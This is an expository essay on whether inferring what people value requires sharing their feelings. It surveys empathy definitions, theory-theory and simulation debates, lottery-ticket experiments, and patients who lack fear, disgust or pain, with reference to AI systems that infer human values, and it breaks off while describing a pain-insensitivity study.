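# Does inferring what people value require feeling what they feel?

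## What exactly is being asked?

Empathy can mean knowing what other people think and feel, sharing their feelings, or caring how they fare. Many people assume that these capacities go together, and that we work out what matters to someone partly by feeling some of what they feel. If so, a mind with no feelings, or with very different ones, should be bad at inferring what people value. Philosophers and psychologists have argued over versions of this idea for more than a century. It became a practical question when engineers began building systems that must infer what people want from what they do and write.

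The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Before that, writers such as David Hume and Adam Smith discussed much the same phenomena under the name "sympathy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry describes modern research as a merger of two traditions. One concerned how people know other minds. Its central figure, Theodor Lipps, held that an observer inwardly imitates another person's expression and so arrives at the feeling behind it. The other, going back to Hume and Smith, concerned what makes people care about one another. Because "empathy" now covers both subjects, readers can easily mistake evidence about why people care about others for evidence about how they know others' minds.

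An invented case helps distinguish them. A widow keeps paying for her late husband's phone line, though nobody uses the phone. She pays because closing the line would erase his voicemail greeting, and she likes to call the number to hear his voice.

### Knowing, sharing and caring

Cognitive empathy means correctly working out what another person thinks, feels or wants, by any method. Someone who realises that the widow is paying for the greeting has shown it, even if they worked this out from her phone bills. (Mindreading is the wider term for attributing mental states to people, correctly or not.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "cognitive empathy" a slightly misleading label because it would cover inferring that a man is sad from his diagnosis of depression, although "empathy" suggests knowing somehow from the inside. The broad definition is useful here because one that required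 knowing from the inside would settle in advance whether accuracy depends on it.

Affective empathy is narrower. De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, a much-used attempt to pin it down, give four conditions, and an observer of the widow has to meet all of them:

1. The observer is in an affective state. A counsellor who concludes from long practice that the widow is grieving, and feels nothing, fails this condition. De Vignemont and Singer call what the counsellor does cognitive perspective-taking.
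2. The observer's state is isomorphic to hers, meaning that it has the same form. Feeling sorry for a grieving woman is not grieving, just as one can pity a jealous friend without being jealous.
3. Observing or imagining her state brings the observer's state about. A neighbour who lost a brother last week may match her grief very closely, but for reasons that have nothing to do with her.
4. The observer knows that she is the source. Emotional contagion fails here: a baby who starts crying because other babies are crying need not have any idea where the distress came from.

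The second condition is imprecise. De Vignemont and Singer leave open whether the two feelings need only match roughly (both people feel bad) or must also match in intensity and detail, and the brain studies they had in 2006 supported both views. Some philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy add that the two feelings must have the same object. On that reading, an observer who is sad because the widow is sad has not shared her grief, since the widow's grief is about her husband and the observer's sadness is about the widow.

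Empathic concern is wanting another person to fare well. It does not require a matching feeling, since a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to prompt it. A matching feeling does not guarantee concern either, because an observer overwhelmed by another's misery can instead feel personal distress, which is mostly about the observer. It is just as easy to understand what someone values without caring about them, or to care without understanding. A phone company's retention team could understand perfectly why the widow will never cancel, and raise her tariff. A devoted son who hates to see her waste money could close the account as a kindness, not understanding why she keeps it.

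### Three ways to the same answer

How might somebody who has not asked her arrive at the widow's reason?

General knowledge could be enough to infer why the widow keeps the phone line. Bereaved people often keep things that carry a trace of the dead, and closing an account usually wipes the mailbox. The bill shows no outgoing calls and one incoming call most Sunday evenings, from her own number. Together, these facts suggest that she keeps the line to hear the greeting, and nobody has to imagine anything to reach that conclusion. This is theory-based inference, which applies learned generalisations about how minds work.

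Another observer imagines being the widow and getting the bill for a useless line that would take two minutes to cancel. The observer finds that they wouldn't want to cancel it, asks themselves why, and thinks of the voice. They then attribute the same reluctance to her. This is simulation, which means running one's own mental processes on another person's situation. It can involve little emotion, since the observer has to notice only a reluctance, which is much milder than grief.

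An old friend of the couple reaches the same conclusion differently, by sitting with the widow while she talks about her husband. The friend starts to grieve too, knows that her grief caused this, and so meets the four conditions. The friend then realizes that part of what they miss is the way he talked, and understands why the phone line matters to her.

Each observer could also have got it wrong. General knowledge is about typical widows, and this one might simply have forgotten a direct debit. People who imagine themselves in her place tend to assume she would react as they would, so someone who could not bear to hear a dead partner's voice will look for another explanation. The friend who feels grief still needs to know a little about voicemail, because a grieving person might keep the line, cancel it in a rage or never open the bill. In real life people presumably combine these approaches.

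When all three write down "she wants to hear his greeting", anyone marking their answers against hers will give them the same mark, however each of them reached the answer. Rosalind Dymond's 1949 test of empathy had this problem. She had pairs of people spend a short time together and then guess how the other would rate themselves on six traits, such as self-confidence and friendliness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* recounts that Lee Cronbach's 1955 critique did lasting damage to tests of this kind. A guesser who believed that Harvard graduates are self-confident could score well on a Harvard graduate without taking that person's perspective, provided the stereotype was true. Two people who both liked to tick the middle of the scale would also look very empathic.

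### What would count as getting it right?

"What does she want?" can mean what the widow feels now, as the greeting plays, what she will choose when the contract comes up for renewal, or what she values. An observer can be right about one and wrong about the others, and each needs its own standard of accuracy. Hall, Schmid Mast and West write in *Accurate interpersonal perception* that measuring accuracy requires a defensible criterion for which answers are correct.

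Researchers have several ways to measure how accurately people infer present feelings. The most careful is probably the one behind psychologist William Ickes's term "empathic accuracy". Researchers film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording, reports what they were thinking and feeling at particular moments, and guesses what the other was thinking and feeling. Independent raters score how closely each guess matches the other person's report. Typical scores are low, around 25 to 35 per cent. Far more studies use photographs of posed faces, where the right answer is whichever emotion the researcher told the model to display. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that one reason is the low cost.

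Most of the evidence on accuracy concerns what someone feels at a given moment, and cost only partly explains this. Cronbach's critique stalled research on judging personality for decades, while work on judging emotion continued, and when Ickes revived the wider field, he chose to study passing thoughts and feelings rather than stable traits. Questionnaires also tend to focus on feelings. Larionow (2025), in *The Dark and Light Sides of Empathy*, gave the Perth Empathy Scale to 786 Polish adults. In its cognitive part, people report whether they can tell by seeing or hearing someone that the person is happy or sad, and in its affective part, whether they then feel happy or sad too. Neither part covers what the other person values. Questionnaires are also a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measuring Empathy* reports no significant correlation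 between scores on empathy scales and measured accuracy.

The clearest test of such an inference is whether it predicts choices, such as whether the widow renews. But a forecaster with almost no understanding of her can pass this test by predicting that she will pay next month because she paid last month. This method fails when the situation changes, such as when the company offers to email her the greeting as a sound file.

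Value is what matters to a person and how much, including things their choices never show, and there is no agreed criterion for identifying it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% use preferences, meaning rankings of options, in their place. Both numbers are rough. The annotators agreed on whether a paper defined value only about three times in four, which is modestly better than chance. The sample also grew out of four well-known papers on training models from human feedback, which tilted it toward preferences. Still, the substitution is clearly common. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that it loses information, because people construct their preferences out of reasons and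 values, and a ranking leaves out most of that content. For example, "prefers keeping the line to cancelling it" is true of the widow but leaves out her husband.

A philosophical account of valuing suggests what a better criterion would involve. Samuel Scheffler proposed that to value something for its own sake is to believe it good, to be susceptible to a range of emotions about it, to experience those emotions as fitting, and to treat considerations about it as reasons for action. In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Kubala (2017) accepts the last three conditions but rejects the first. Kubala gives the example of Rafael, who thinks professional sport is worthless but spends the 2008 European Cup in Munich, starts planning his time around the matches and is dejected when Germany lose the final. Rafael finds his dejection appropriate but still denies that football is worth anything. If Kubala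 is right that Rafael values football anyway, then people's statements about what they value are only evidence of what they value, and the widow might call the phone line silly even though she values it.

The same paper offers a way to tell means from ends. Someone who values a thing only as a means would give it up without a sense of loss once the same goods were available elsewhere. Suppose the widow gets her sound file. If she cancels the line contentedly, it was a means to hearing his voice. If she keeps paying, perhaps it matters to her to dial his number and have him answer. Neither her payment record nor her mood on a given Sunday would have distinguished the two. To be accurate about what she values, an observer would therefore have to get a whole pattern right: what it would hurt her to lose, which substitutes she would accept, and what she would count as a reason. These can conflict,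 as they do in Rafael, and it isn't obvious how to score an observer when that happens.

Scheffler's account makes emotion part of valuing, but this does not by itself show that a judge of values must have feelings, because the emotions it requires are the widow's. An observer has to know that she would be stricken if the greeting vanished, and knowing this is different from being stricken.

### Three claims about an unfeeling observer

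The suspicion that a system without feelings must misjudge people could amount to any of these:

- In principle, no unfeeling system could infer people's values well, however much it knew.
- In practice, feeling makes the inference much easier, though other routes exist.
- Through the data, an unfeeling system can do it, but only because people who feel have supplied the evidence.

One clear case of inferring what people value well without feeling what they feel would disprove the claim that such feeling is required in principle. Whether a case counts depends on what "well" means. The fair standard is human performance, which is not very high, judging by Ickes's scores for inferring momentary thoughts and feelings.

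No number of counterexamples would refute the in-practice claim, because it concerns speed, effort and how much information an observer needs. De Vignemont and Singer propose a version of it in an opinion article. They doubt that sharing an emotion is a more direct way to understand what someone feels, but they think it is a faster way to predict what that person will do next, because the shared emotion also activates the motives and action tendencies that go with it. They add that the accuracy of the prediction is limited by how much the two people's experience overlaps. An observer who has never had vertigo can hardly share the terror of someone with vertigo who is looking over a drop, and may have to work it out by reasoning instead.

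The vertigo case also bears on the claim about data. Suppose a language model, given the widow's phone bill, immediately names the voicemail greeting. A likely explanation is that its training text included accounts by bereaved people of recordings they could not delete. The inference would then depend on grief that other people had felt and described. On this explanation, the model can make the inference, but its accuracy should fall wherever people have not put what matters to them into words. The same applies to people, since anyone who has never had vertigo relies on what sufferers report. A defender of feeling can answer that such a person has at least been frightened, and so has a related experience to build on, while an unfeeling system has none. How much that experience helps is partly a matter for experiment.

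"Unfeeling" is also ambiguous, because a system might have something like affective empathy in stronger or weaker senses. It might have felt experience, as people do when they are in pain. It might have only functional emotions, which are internal states that guide behaviour in some of the ways emotions do, whether or not anything is felt. Or it might merely have a mind built like a human one, with similar wants and ways of planning, so that running its own processes on the widow's situation produces a humanlike answer without any emotion. An argument that accuracy requires a humanlike mind is therefore not enough to show that it requires felt experience.

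Research on humans does not automatically favour the felt reading. De Vignemont and Singer report that some philosophers treat empathy as a conscious experience of what the other's feeling is like, while neuroscientists tend to hold that people share affect automatically and without noticing. If the neuroscientists are right, some human affective empathy is unfelt, and evidence that affective empathy improves accuracy would support the functional reading at least as well as the felt one.

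Whether any AI system feels anything is unsettled, and this report leaves the question open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a current textbook, presents both functionalism, roughly the view that a state's role in a system makes it the mental state it is, and rejections of that view. While the dispute lasts, a language model that inferred values as well as people do could not quite refute the in-principle claim, because its defenders could still keep the claim if they were willing to say that the model feels something.

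## How do people read one another's minds?

Whether an unfeeling system could judge people's values depends partly on how people do it. If they use their own minds to simulate being in someone else's situation, a system with a very different mind cannot use the same method. If they rely on what they have learned about people in general, any system that can learn the same things can use that method too.

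Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, illustrate the choice between theory and simulation with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how a new design will behave at a certain speed can calculate it from the specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or build a model, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. The wind tunnel also requires some theory, because someone has to decide which features of the plane to copy, but after that nobody has to calculate how the plane will behave. Philosophers who believe in simulation think each of us already has a working model of other people, namely our own mind.

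### Knowing how minds work

Theory-based inference, which philosophers call the "theory-theory", was the standard account in cognitive science when simulation was proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives examples of the laws people would be applying. Someone with working eyes who looks towards an object in good conditions will normally see it. Someone who wants a result and believes an action will bring it about will normally decide to act. The widow wants to hear her husband's greeting and believes that paying the bill preserves it, so she will pay. Defenders of the theory-theory think people know these laws tacitly, much as speakers know the grammar of their language, but disagree about whether children work them out from evidence or are born with the core of them.

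*Second Thoughts on Simulation* (Stich and Nichols, 1995) uses "theory" broadly, to mean any internally stored body of information about minds. The information may consist of laws, rules of thumb or typical cases, and the brain may store it as something like sentences or as a network of connection strengths. It may turn out to be more like knowing how to cook, or knowing what counts as rude, than like physics. So showing that nobody could write down the laws of human behaviour would not refute the theory-theory in this broad form.

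Some of the early evidence came from children's mistakes. In one experiment, a child and a companion saw that a container held only chocolate nuts, and then learned that someone had moved one into a bag. Four-year-olds worked out what was in the bag, but most of them denied that the companion, who had the same information, could know. If they had simply put themselves in the companion's place, they should have got this right. Their mistake would make sense if they had not yet learned that people gain knowledge by inference. Stich and Nichols relied heavily on this result in 1992, but by 1995, after critics had found serious problems with it, they were reluctant to put much weight on it.

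### Three versions of simulation

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed simulation in 1986, and Alvin Goldman took it up soon afterwards. All three start from the idea that someone who already has a mechanism for making decisions shouldn't also need a stored theory of how people make them. They differ over how the simulation works.

Goldman treats simulation as a hypothesis about how the mind works, which experiments could confirm or refute. Heal thinks we can know part of it to be true without experiments, but she limits simulation to thoughts that lead to one another intelligibly. If I know that you want sushi and believe that a certain restaurant delivers, I can think the matter through and conclude that you will call the restaurant. If I know only that you have swallowed some drug, I can't work out its effects this way and need information about what the drug does. Much of emotional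 life falls between these cases. I can understand the widow's reluctance to lose the greeting by thinking it through, but her snapping at a cashier that afternoon may be mostly due to lack of sleep.

In Gordon's version, the most radical, the simulator is like an actor who becomes the character, so that "I" now refers to the other person. To find out whether that person believes the shop is open, the simulator just asks, from within the role, whether the shop is open. On this account, the simulator doesn't need to inspect their own mind, or even to form the judgement "she believes that...". Stich and Nichols find this "imaginative identification" unclear. If Gordon means that people use conscious imagery every time they predict others, the claim is plainly false, since they often predict others without it. If he means that people sometimes use imagery, everyone already agrees. If he means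 something else, Stich and Nichols think he needs to explain the process.

### Goldman's model, step by step

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the widow will cancel the line once she has the sound file. In Goldman's model, the observer first generates pretend inputs: her beliefs (the file is a faithful copy, the line costs money) and her wants (to hear his voice, perhaps to ring him up). The observer feeds these into their own decision-making system, which runs offline, meaning that its output does not lead to action. The system produces an imagined decision, say to keep paying. The observer then introspects, recognises this state as a decision, and attributes it to the widow.

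Throughout, the observer has to quarantine their own states. Someone who hates waste, or who finds recorded voices creepy, must keep those attitudes from affecting how they read the other person. Simulation theorists think that by default people attribute their own states to others without adjustment. Quarantine takes effort, so these theorists expect people to project their own views onto others fairly often, and people do.

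This procedure starts with wants and ends with a decision. Anyone trying to discover what the widow values has to work backwards from her decisions to her wants. Gordon and Goldman suggest that people do this by trial, feeding in different pairs of beliefs and wants until one produces the behaviour they saw. But many pairs can produce the same behaviour. A stranger who addresses you in a foreign language in a restaurant may need directions and think you speak nothing else, or may hope to impress you or make you laugh. Knowledge of the stranger rules out some of these explanations. Goldman proposes that people choose among the rest by assuming the other person is like them and picking whatever seems natural.

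So an observer needs to resemble the widow both in how they get from wants to decisions and in which wants seem likely to them. The second resemblance probably matters more for judging values, because an observer could reason exactly as she does and still never think of a voicemail greeting as something to want. But an observer could also learn what people are likely to want, and that learned sense is hard to distinguish from theory.

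### Mirroring and imagining

Goldman calls the imaginative procedure high-level simulation, which is typically conscious and under voluntary control. Low-level simulation is mirroring, in which seeing a sign of another person's state automatically activates the mechanism that produces the same state in the observer. The idea began in Parma, where Giacomo Rizzolatti's team found neurons in macaques that fired both when the monkey grasped an object and when it watched an experimenter do so. In the human study most relevant to feeling, published in 2003, Wicker and colleagues scanned people while they watched films of disgusted faces and again while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula responded preferentially in both conditions.

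Mirroring an emotion involves something like having it, but mirroring in Goldman's sense is typically unconscious, and an observer who mirrors someone's disgust only sometimes notices feeling it. Mirroring somebody's grasp of a mug involves no emotion at all. People are usually aware of using their imagination to read minds, but what they imagine may be a sight, a belief or a decision, with hardly any emotion in it. The way neuroscientists use the word "mirroring" can obscure the fact that it need not be felt. The abstract of *Two Mechanisms for Simulating Other Minds* describes mirroring as experiencing the same current state as the other person, whereas Goldman's definition requires only that the same mechanism become active.

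Whether mirroring helps people read minds is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the brain recordings establish only a correlation. The philosopher Pierre Jacob proposes that the brain first works out what someone intends by other means, then mirrors the action to anticipate the next movement. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, challenges the strength of Goldman's brain evidence. Goldman regards emotion as the stronger case, mainly because some patients who lose an emotion also have trouble recognising it in faces.

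Even if he is right about faces, mirroring can play only a small part in judging values, because it picks up only states that show in the face or body at that moment. An observer has to imagine or infer which substitutes the widow would accept.

### The price of a lottery ticket

Stich and Nichols tried to distinguish the two accounts by looking for cases where people don't know about some quirk of how minds work. If people predict others by running their own minds, the quirk will affect their predictions even if they don't know about it, whereas people who predict from a theory will miss any quirk the theory leaves out.

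Ellen Langer organised a football pool in an insurance office and sold tickets at a dollar each, letting some people choose their tickets and assigning tickets to the others. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. Those given no choice asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the experiment to several large undergraduate classes, and almost nobody predicted the difference. Stich and Nichols argued that if the students had been simulating the ticket holders, their own minds would have produced the same difference, and they would have predicted it.

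Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris replied that the students had used the wrong pretend inputs. The students heard about both versions of the sale within a couple of minutes, while Langer's buyers met only one and kept their tickets for days. Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism and, with colleagues, ran a more careful experiment in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. Thirty people received a ticket for a $30 lottery, and half of them chose their ticket. After about five minutes of judging whether sentences were grammatical, they each named a selling price. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $6.29 on average, and the others asked for $1.60. Another 77 people watched a video of someone going through one version of the procedure and predicted the selling price.

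| | Ticket chosen | Ticket handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Price that sellers asked | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| Price that observers predicted | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| The same, without predictions above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 |

Neither difference between the observers' predictions was statistically significant. The observers correctly predicted 84% of the answers on the grammar task, so they had been paying attention. But with the most extreme guesses excluded, their predictions differed in the right direction by $1.15, about a quarter of the real gap, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. The observers therefore seem to have missed most of the effect, though not necessarily all of it.

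A group led by Anton Kühberger then tried to reproduce Langer's effect and could not. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) replied that this did not matter. Their own sellers had shown the effect, they argued, and observers from the same pool ought to have predicted it, whatever its cause. They granted that their argument would fail if the effect were not real. With fifteen sellers in each group, chance is hard to rule out.

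The wrong-inputs reply also has some evidence in its favor. In another of the quirks from 1992, shoppers choosing among identical garments strongly preferred the one on the far right, which few people expect. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found that this bias appears only in a particular spatial arrangement, and that people predict it correctly when they have enough information to imagine the scene.

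But pretend inputs always differ from real ones somehow, so unless simulation theorists specify in advance which differences matter, they could use this reply to explain away any failed prediction. Stich and Nichols also cite a 1973 study in which Bierbrauer re-enacted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, where an experimenter orders volunteers to give what seem to be painful shocks. Both the people who watched the re-enactment and those who played the volunteer greatly underestimated how many others would obey.

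The hardest case for simulation is an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler that Nichols, Stich and Leslie cite. Students examined a mug with their university's logo. About half of them imagined owning it and predicted the price at which they would give it up. Then everyone received a mug and named a real price. In one group the average prediction was $3.73, but the same people then asked for $5.40. (Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46.) The students were predicting their own behavior, so the error is hard to explain by a difference in kind between the predictor's mind and the target's. It is also hard to blame on a faulty pretend input, because "I own that mug" is about as simple as such inputs get.

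A simulation theorist could answer that imagining ownership doesn't produce the attachment that ownership does. That seems psychologically plausible to me, and it would support the view that accuracy requires feeling, because the students' simulation would have lacked a feeling. But a reader who has never wanted a mug can now correct the forecast by adding a couple of dollars. Knowing about the effect makes up for not feeling it, at least for effects that somebody has already measured.

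### A division of labour

Few people now defend either account alone. By 1995 Stich and Nichols had themselves moved partway toward simulation. They accepted Harris's example that people predict which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical by reading each sentence, noticing how it sounds to them, and assuming that others will agree. They were undecided about whether people predict one another's inferences by reasoning from pretend premises, and remained deeply sceptical that people predict decisions by running their own decision-making offline. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) concluded that so many different processes are called "simulation" that it is not useful to ask which side is right.

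Stich and Nichols's 2003 book proposes a hybrid account in which people rely mainly on tacit theory, often supplemented by simulation. Goldman and Heal also accept hybrids, but give simulation the main role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some mixture will probably prevail, but there is too little evidence to establish what each part does. In Stich and Nichols's account, the case for simulation is strongest for judgments about grammar and shared factual beliefs, which involve little emotion. If they are right, human mindreading is a rather weak argument for the importance of feeling.

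### Do reasons have to be re-enacted?

None of these experiments would settle the matter for Karsten Stueber. In *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006), he argues that to understand someone's reasons, one must not only find the belief and the want that caused an action but also see how the considerations counted in favour of it from that person's point of view. Whether a thought counts as a reason depends on indefinitely many other thoughts, and Stueber doubts that any theory could list in advance which ones are relevant. People work this out by thinking the question through as if it were their own. He calls this re-enactive empathy and holds that it is essential to understanding others as rational agents.

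Everyday generalisations do seem to need this kind of help. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar. Anyone can apply that rule without imagining anything, but people seem to recognise its exceptions by putting themselves in Jimmy's position, not by consulting a list. They see at once, for example, that the rule won't hold if the dollar has fallen out of his grandmother's purse. Valuing something includes treating facts about it as reasons, so an observer who couldn't tell what counts as a reason for the widow would be poor at judging her values.

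One answer is that someone can judge another person's mind accurately without fully understanding it. Gordon similarly argues that a creature unable to project itself into others could not represent them as subjects at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that such a creature might still predict, explain and coordinate with people by using a theory of their internal states, without thinking of those states as belonging to an "I". The same reply applies to Stueber's argument. An observer who never re-enacts the widow's reasoning may fail to understand her in some rich sense, but might still identify her reason correctly and say what would change her mind.

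Although nobody can write out a theory of relevance, people may still judge relevance without re-enacting another person's thinking. In Stich and Nichols's broad sense, a theory can include knowledge that works from typical cases and that people cannot state. People can also re-enact a line of thought without feeling anything. A defender of Stueber could respond that emotion makes some considerations stand out to humans and others fade, so a reasoner without feelings would struggle to set aside irrelevant facts. That claim needs evidence about how people actually judge relevance.

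### Minds too complex to model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gives a different reason for thinking that people must simulate one another. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, on the website Read the Sequences, he argues that a human brain is far too complicated to work out from the outside, and that an equally complex system unlike ourselves would take scientists lifetimes to understand. People can predict one another only because they have similar brains and can each configure their own to imitate the other's, using machinery they do not understand. This method, which he calls "empathic inference", fails for minds with different emotions. An alien with no sense of humour, for example, might not understand why anyone would want to watch the Marx Brothers.

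An AI system without emotions closely resembles that alien, but Yudkowsky concludes that it could understand us. In *Sympathetic Minds*, another essay on the site, he describes empathy as a human way of predicting other minds, but not the only possible one. An AI could build a separate model of a person, run it with whatever algorithms suited it, and treat the result as a hypothesis like any other, without putting itself into a similar state. (He distinguishes this predictive ability from sympathy, by which he means being pained by another's pain.) The obstacle he describes is therefore the limited time and ingenuity of human theorists.

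I question whether the obstacle is as large as Yudkowsky makes it, even for humans. An observer can judge that a widow would hate to lose a recording without modelling her whole brain from scratch, which would be hopeless. A few generalisations and a phone bill may be enough. Human observers can also ask people about themselves, so they don't have to come up with every hypothesis on their own. Yudkowsky's own example of a truly alien process is natural selection, which biologists came to understand when they stopped putting themselves in its place and used experiments and mathematics, though evolution is much simpler to describe than a brain. His argument is strongest when a person is in an unfamiliar predicament, where generalisations no longer help and the observer has little to go on except their own response.

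### How alike is alike enough?

Simulation only works between similar systems. Daniel Dennett made this point in 1987 as an objection. He argued that if I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends entirely on what I know about bridges. He thought that pretending to be another person was no different, and that simulation was therefore a form of theorizing. Heal and Goldman agreed about the bridge, but answered that I can simulate another person without a theory of how their mental processes work, because my own are relevantly like theirs and I can let them run.

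How much feeling matters depends on what "relevantly like" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several respects in which a simulated state might resemble the original: its content, its role in the mind, its basis in the brain, and what it is like to have it. Only the last is about felt experience. An imagined decision to keep the phone line can match the widow's in content and in how it follows from her wants, while involving little feeling. Some definitions also require the simulator to reuse the same type of mechanism that ordinarily produces the state. Heal objects to this requirement, arguing that if a second mechanism followed exactly the same logic as the one that makes our real decisions, its output should also count as a simulation. By her standard, a machine could simulate a human decision if it weighed wants and beliefs as a person does.

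In Goldman's model, an observer who mirrors another person's disgust must enter a state that shares the brain basis of disgust. That state is usually unconscious, so the model does not require the observer to feel disgusted.

Theory-based inference doesn't depend on similarity between the observer and the person observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary super-reasoner called Rosanna, who knows so much about vision that she can generate the right visual image by reasoning, without reusing her visual system. An observer who knew as much about grief could work out what the widow would refuse to give up, even without ever having lost anyone. People may know far less than that about grief, and may rely on their own feelings as a result. In that case, feeling would substitute for information, and experiments can measure how much information it replaces.

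## Do people who lack an emotion fail to recognise it in others?

If people use their own fear to recognise fear in others, someone who can no longer feel fear should also stop recognising it, but their ability to recognise anger and sadness should not change. A few neurological patients seemed to fit this prediction, and Goldman's case for emotional mirroring relies mainly on them. Their conditions are also more specific than psychopathy or autism, which affect much more than one feeling.

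A patient who can neither feel an emotion nor recognise it in others is weak evidence that recognition depends on feeling, because one injury can damage two separate abilities that rely on neighbouring brain tissue. A patient who still recognises the emotion would be much more informative, provided they really can no longer feel it.

### SM and fear

SM is a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that left calcium deposits in both of her amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that researchers have long associated with fear. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that she could not identify fear in pictures of faces or draw a frightened face, although she managed happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. She also seemed to lack fear herself, and *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, a 2026 article, mentions her many "fearless behaviors". For about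 ten years, SM seemed to fit the prediction that people who lack an emotion fail to recognise it in others.

In 2005 Ralph Adolphs's team, which had first reported SM's difficulty, found that it arose because she did not look at people's eyes, whatever their expression. This had little effect on how well she recognised most emotions, which also show elsewhere in the face, but the eyes are the most important feature for recognising fear. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fearful faces normally. Without reminders, she soon went back to avoiding people's eyes, according to Mind Hacks' *Fear can be found in the eyes* (2005). *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* (Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers, 2009) adds that she has no trouble recognising fear in people's voices or in their posture and movements.

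SM's amygdalae were no healthier after the instruction than before it. Whatever the damage had taken from her, a person can do without it and still see that a face is frightened. The result suggests a humbler role for emotion, as something that steers attention. Most people look at the eyes without being told, whereas SM needed somebody to tell her repeatedly. That would be a real advantage of having a working emotional system, though a spoken instruction could stand in for it. (The explanation does leave one thing unaccounted for. If SM knew all along what fear does to the eyes, it is odd that she couldn't draw it.)

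But SM's case doesn't clearly refute the need for feeling either, because it is unclear how much fear she lacks. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* also notes that she can feel panic, and Bastiaansen and colleagues describe her emotions around other people as normal. If she feels fear, her success with the eyes cannot show that feeling fear is unnecessary.

Bastiaansen and colleagues report that about half of the known patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. The extent of the damage matters, since *Fear and the human amygdala* (1995) found an impairment only when both sides were affected. Age may matter too. SM's damage came very early, whereas patients whose damage came later in life recognise fearful faces normally. Adolphs's team therefore suggested that people need the amygdala to learn about fear but not to use what they have learned. If so, someone who never had the relevant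 response would be worse at recognising the emotion than someone who lost it as an adult, and a system that has never felt anything might have the same difficulty.

### NK and disgust

NK was a 25-year-old man whose stroke damaged his insula, a region of cortex that responds to foul tastes and smells, and the nearby putamen. The journalist Bower reported in *Man's brain incurs disgusting loss* that NK lost much of his ability to feel disgust but had average intelligence and good sight and hearing. Andrew Calder's team compared him with 20 uninjured adults. On questionnaires about imagined situations, he reported normal anger and fear but much less disgust. He was also bad at recognising disgust in other people. Bastiaansen and colleagues cite NK and a second patient with similar damage as evidence that this part of the brain is essential for both feeling and recognising disgust.

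*Disgust and Huntington's disease* tested more than the recognition of facial expressions. Fourteen people with Huntington's, an inherited brain disease, and 14 healthy people completed seven tasks. The patients understood disgust words normally, but they reacted abnormally to unpleasant smells and were worse at recognising disgust in voices, classifying disgusting pictures and knowing which things disgust people. The last finding is the most relevant here, because knowing what would disgust someone is closer to knowing what they value than naming an expression is. But Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) point out in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* that Huntington's usually damages much of the brain and impairs thinking generally. The patients may therefore have lost their feelings and their knowledge separately.

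Studies of insula damage since NK conflict. *Dynamical predictions of insular hubs for social cognition* cites a patient who still felt and recognised disgust after a stroke in the right insula. *Structural integrity of the insula and emotional facial recognition performance following stroke*, from 2023, found no specific role for the insula in recognising disgust, as had an earlier report on people who had surgery on one insula. Holtmann, Bruchmann and colleagues (2020), in *Lateralized Deficits of Disgust Processing After Insula-Basal Ganglia Damage*, compared groups of patients because the single cases disagreed so much, and found that the effects depended on which side of the brain was damaged.

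All this is evidence against the insula being a dedicated centre for disgust, but much weaker evidence against a link between feeling disgust and recognising it. The patient with the right-sided stroke had lost neither ability, so that case fits the prediction. A counterexample would be someone who no longer feels disgust but still recognises it easily, and researchers can't identify such a person from a brain scan. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes someone with damage to both insulae, the amygdalae and the anterior cingulate (another region associated with pain) who was still aware of pain's unpleasantness.

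The best evidence that losing a feeling impairs the ability to recognise it in others comes from studies of disgust, but this evidence rests mainly on two patients whose injuries could have impaired feeling and recognition independently.

### People who have never felt pain

Pain allows a better test, because researchers can check directly whether someone reacts to it. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied people with congenital insensitivity to pain, who have felt almost no ordinary pain since birth. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) reports that none of the twelve patients winced, pulled away or felt discomfort when researchers pricked and pinched them or applied temperatures of 0 and 50°C to their limbs and faces. Their condition comes from a fault in the nerve fibres that carry pain signals to the brain, so unlike SM and NK, they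 had no brain injury that might independently have affected how they read other people.

The patients and a healthy comparison group judged other people's pain in three ways. They read short descriptions of events, such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt. They also judged pain from facial expressions and from clips of accidents, including a boxer straining an ankle and a woman falling on a treadmill, in which they could not see the person's face or hear a cry.

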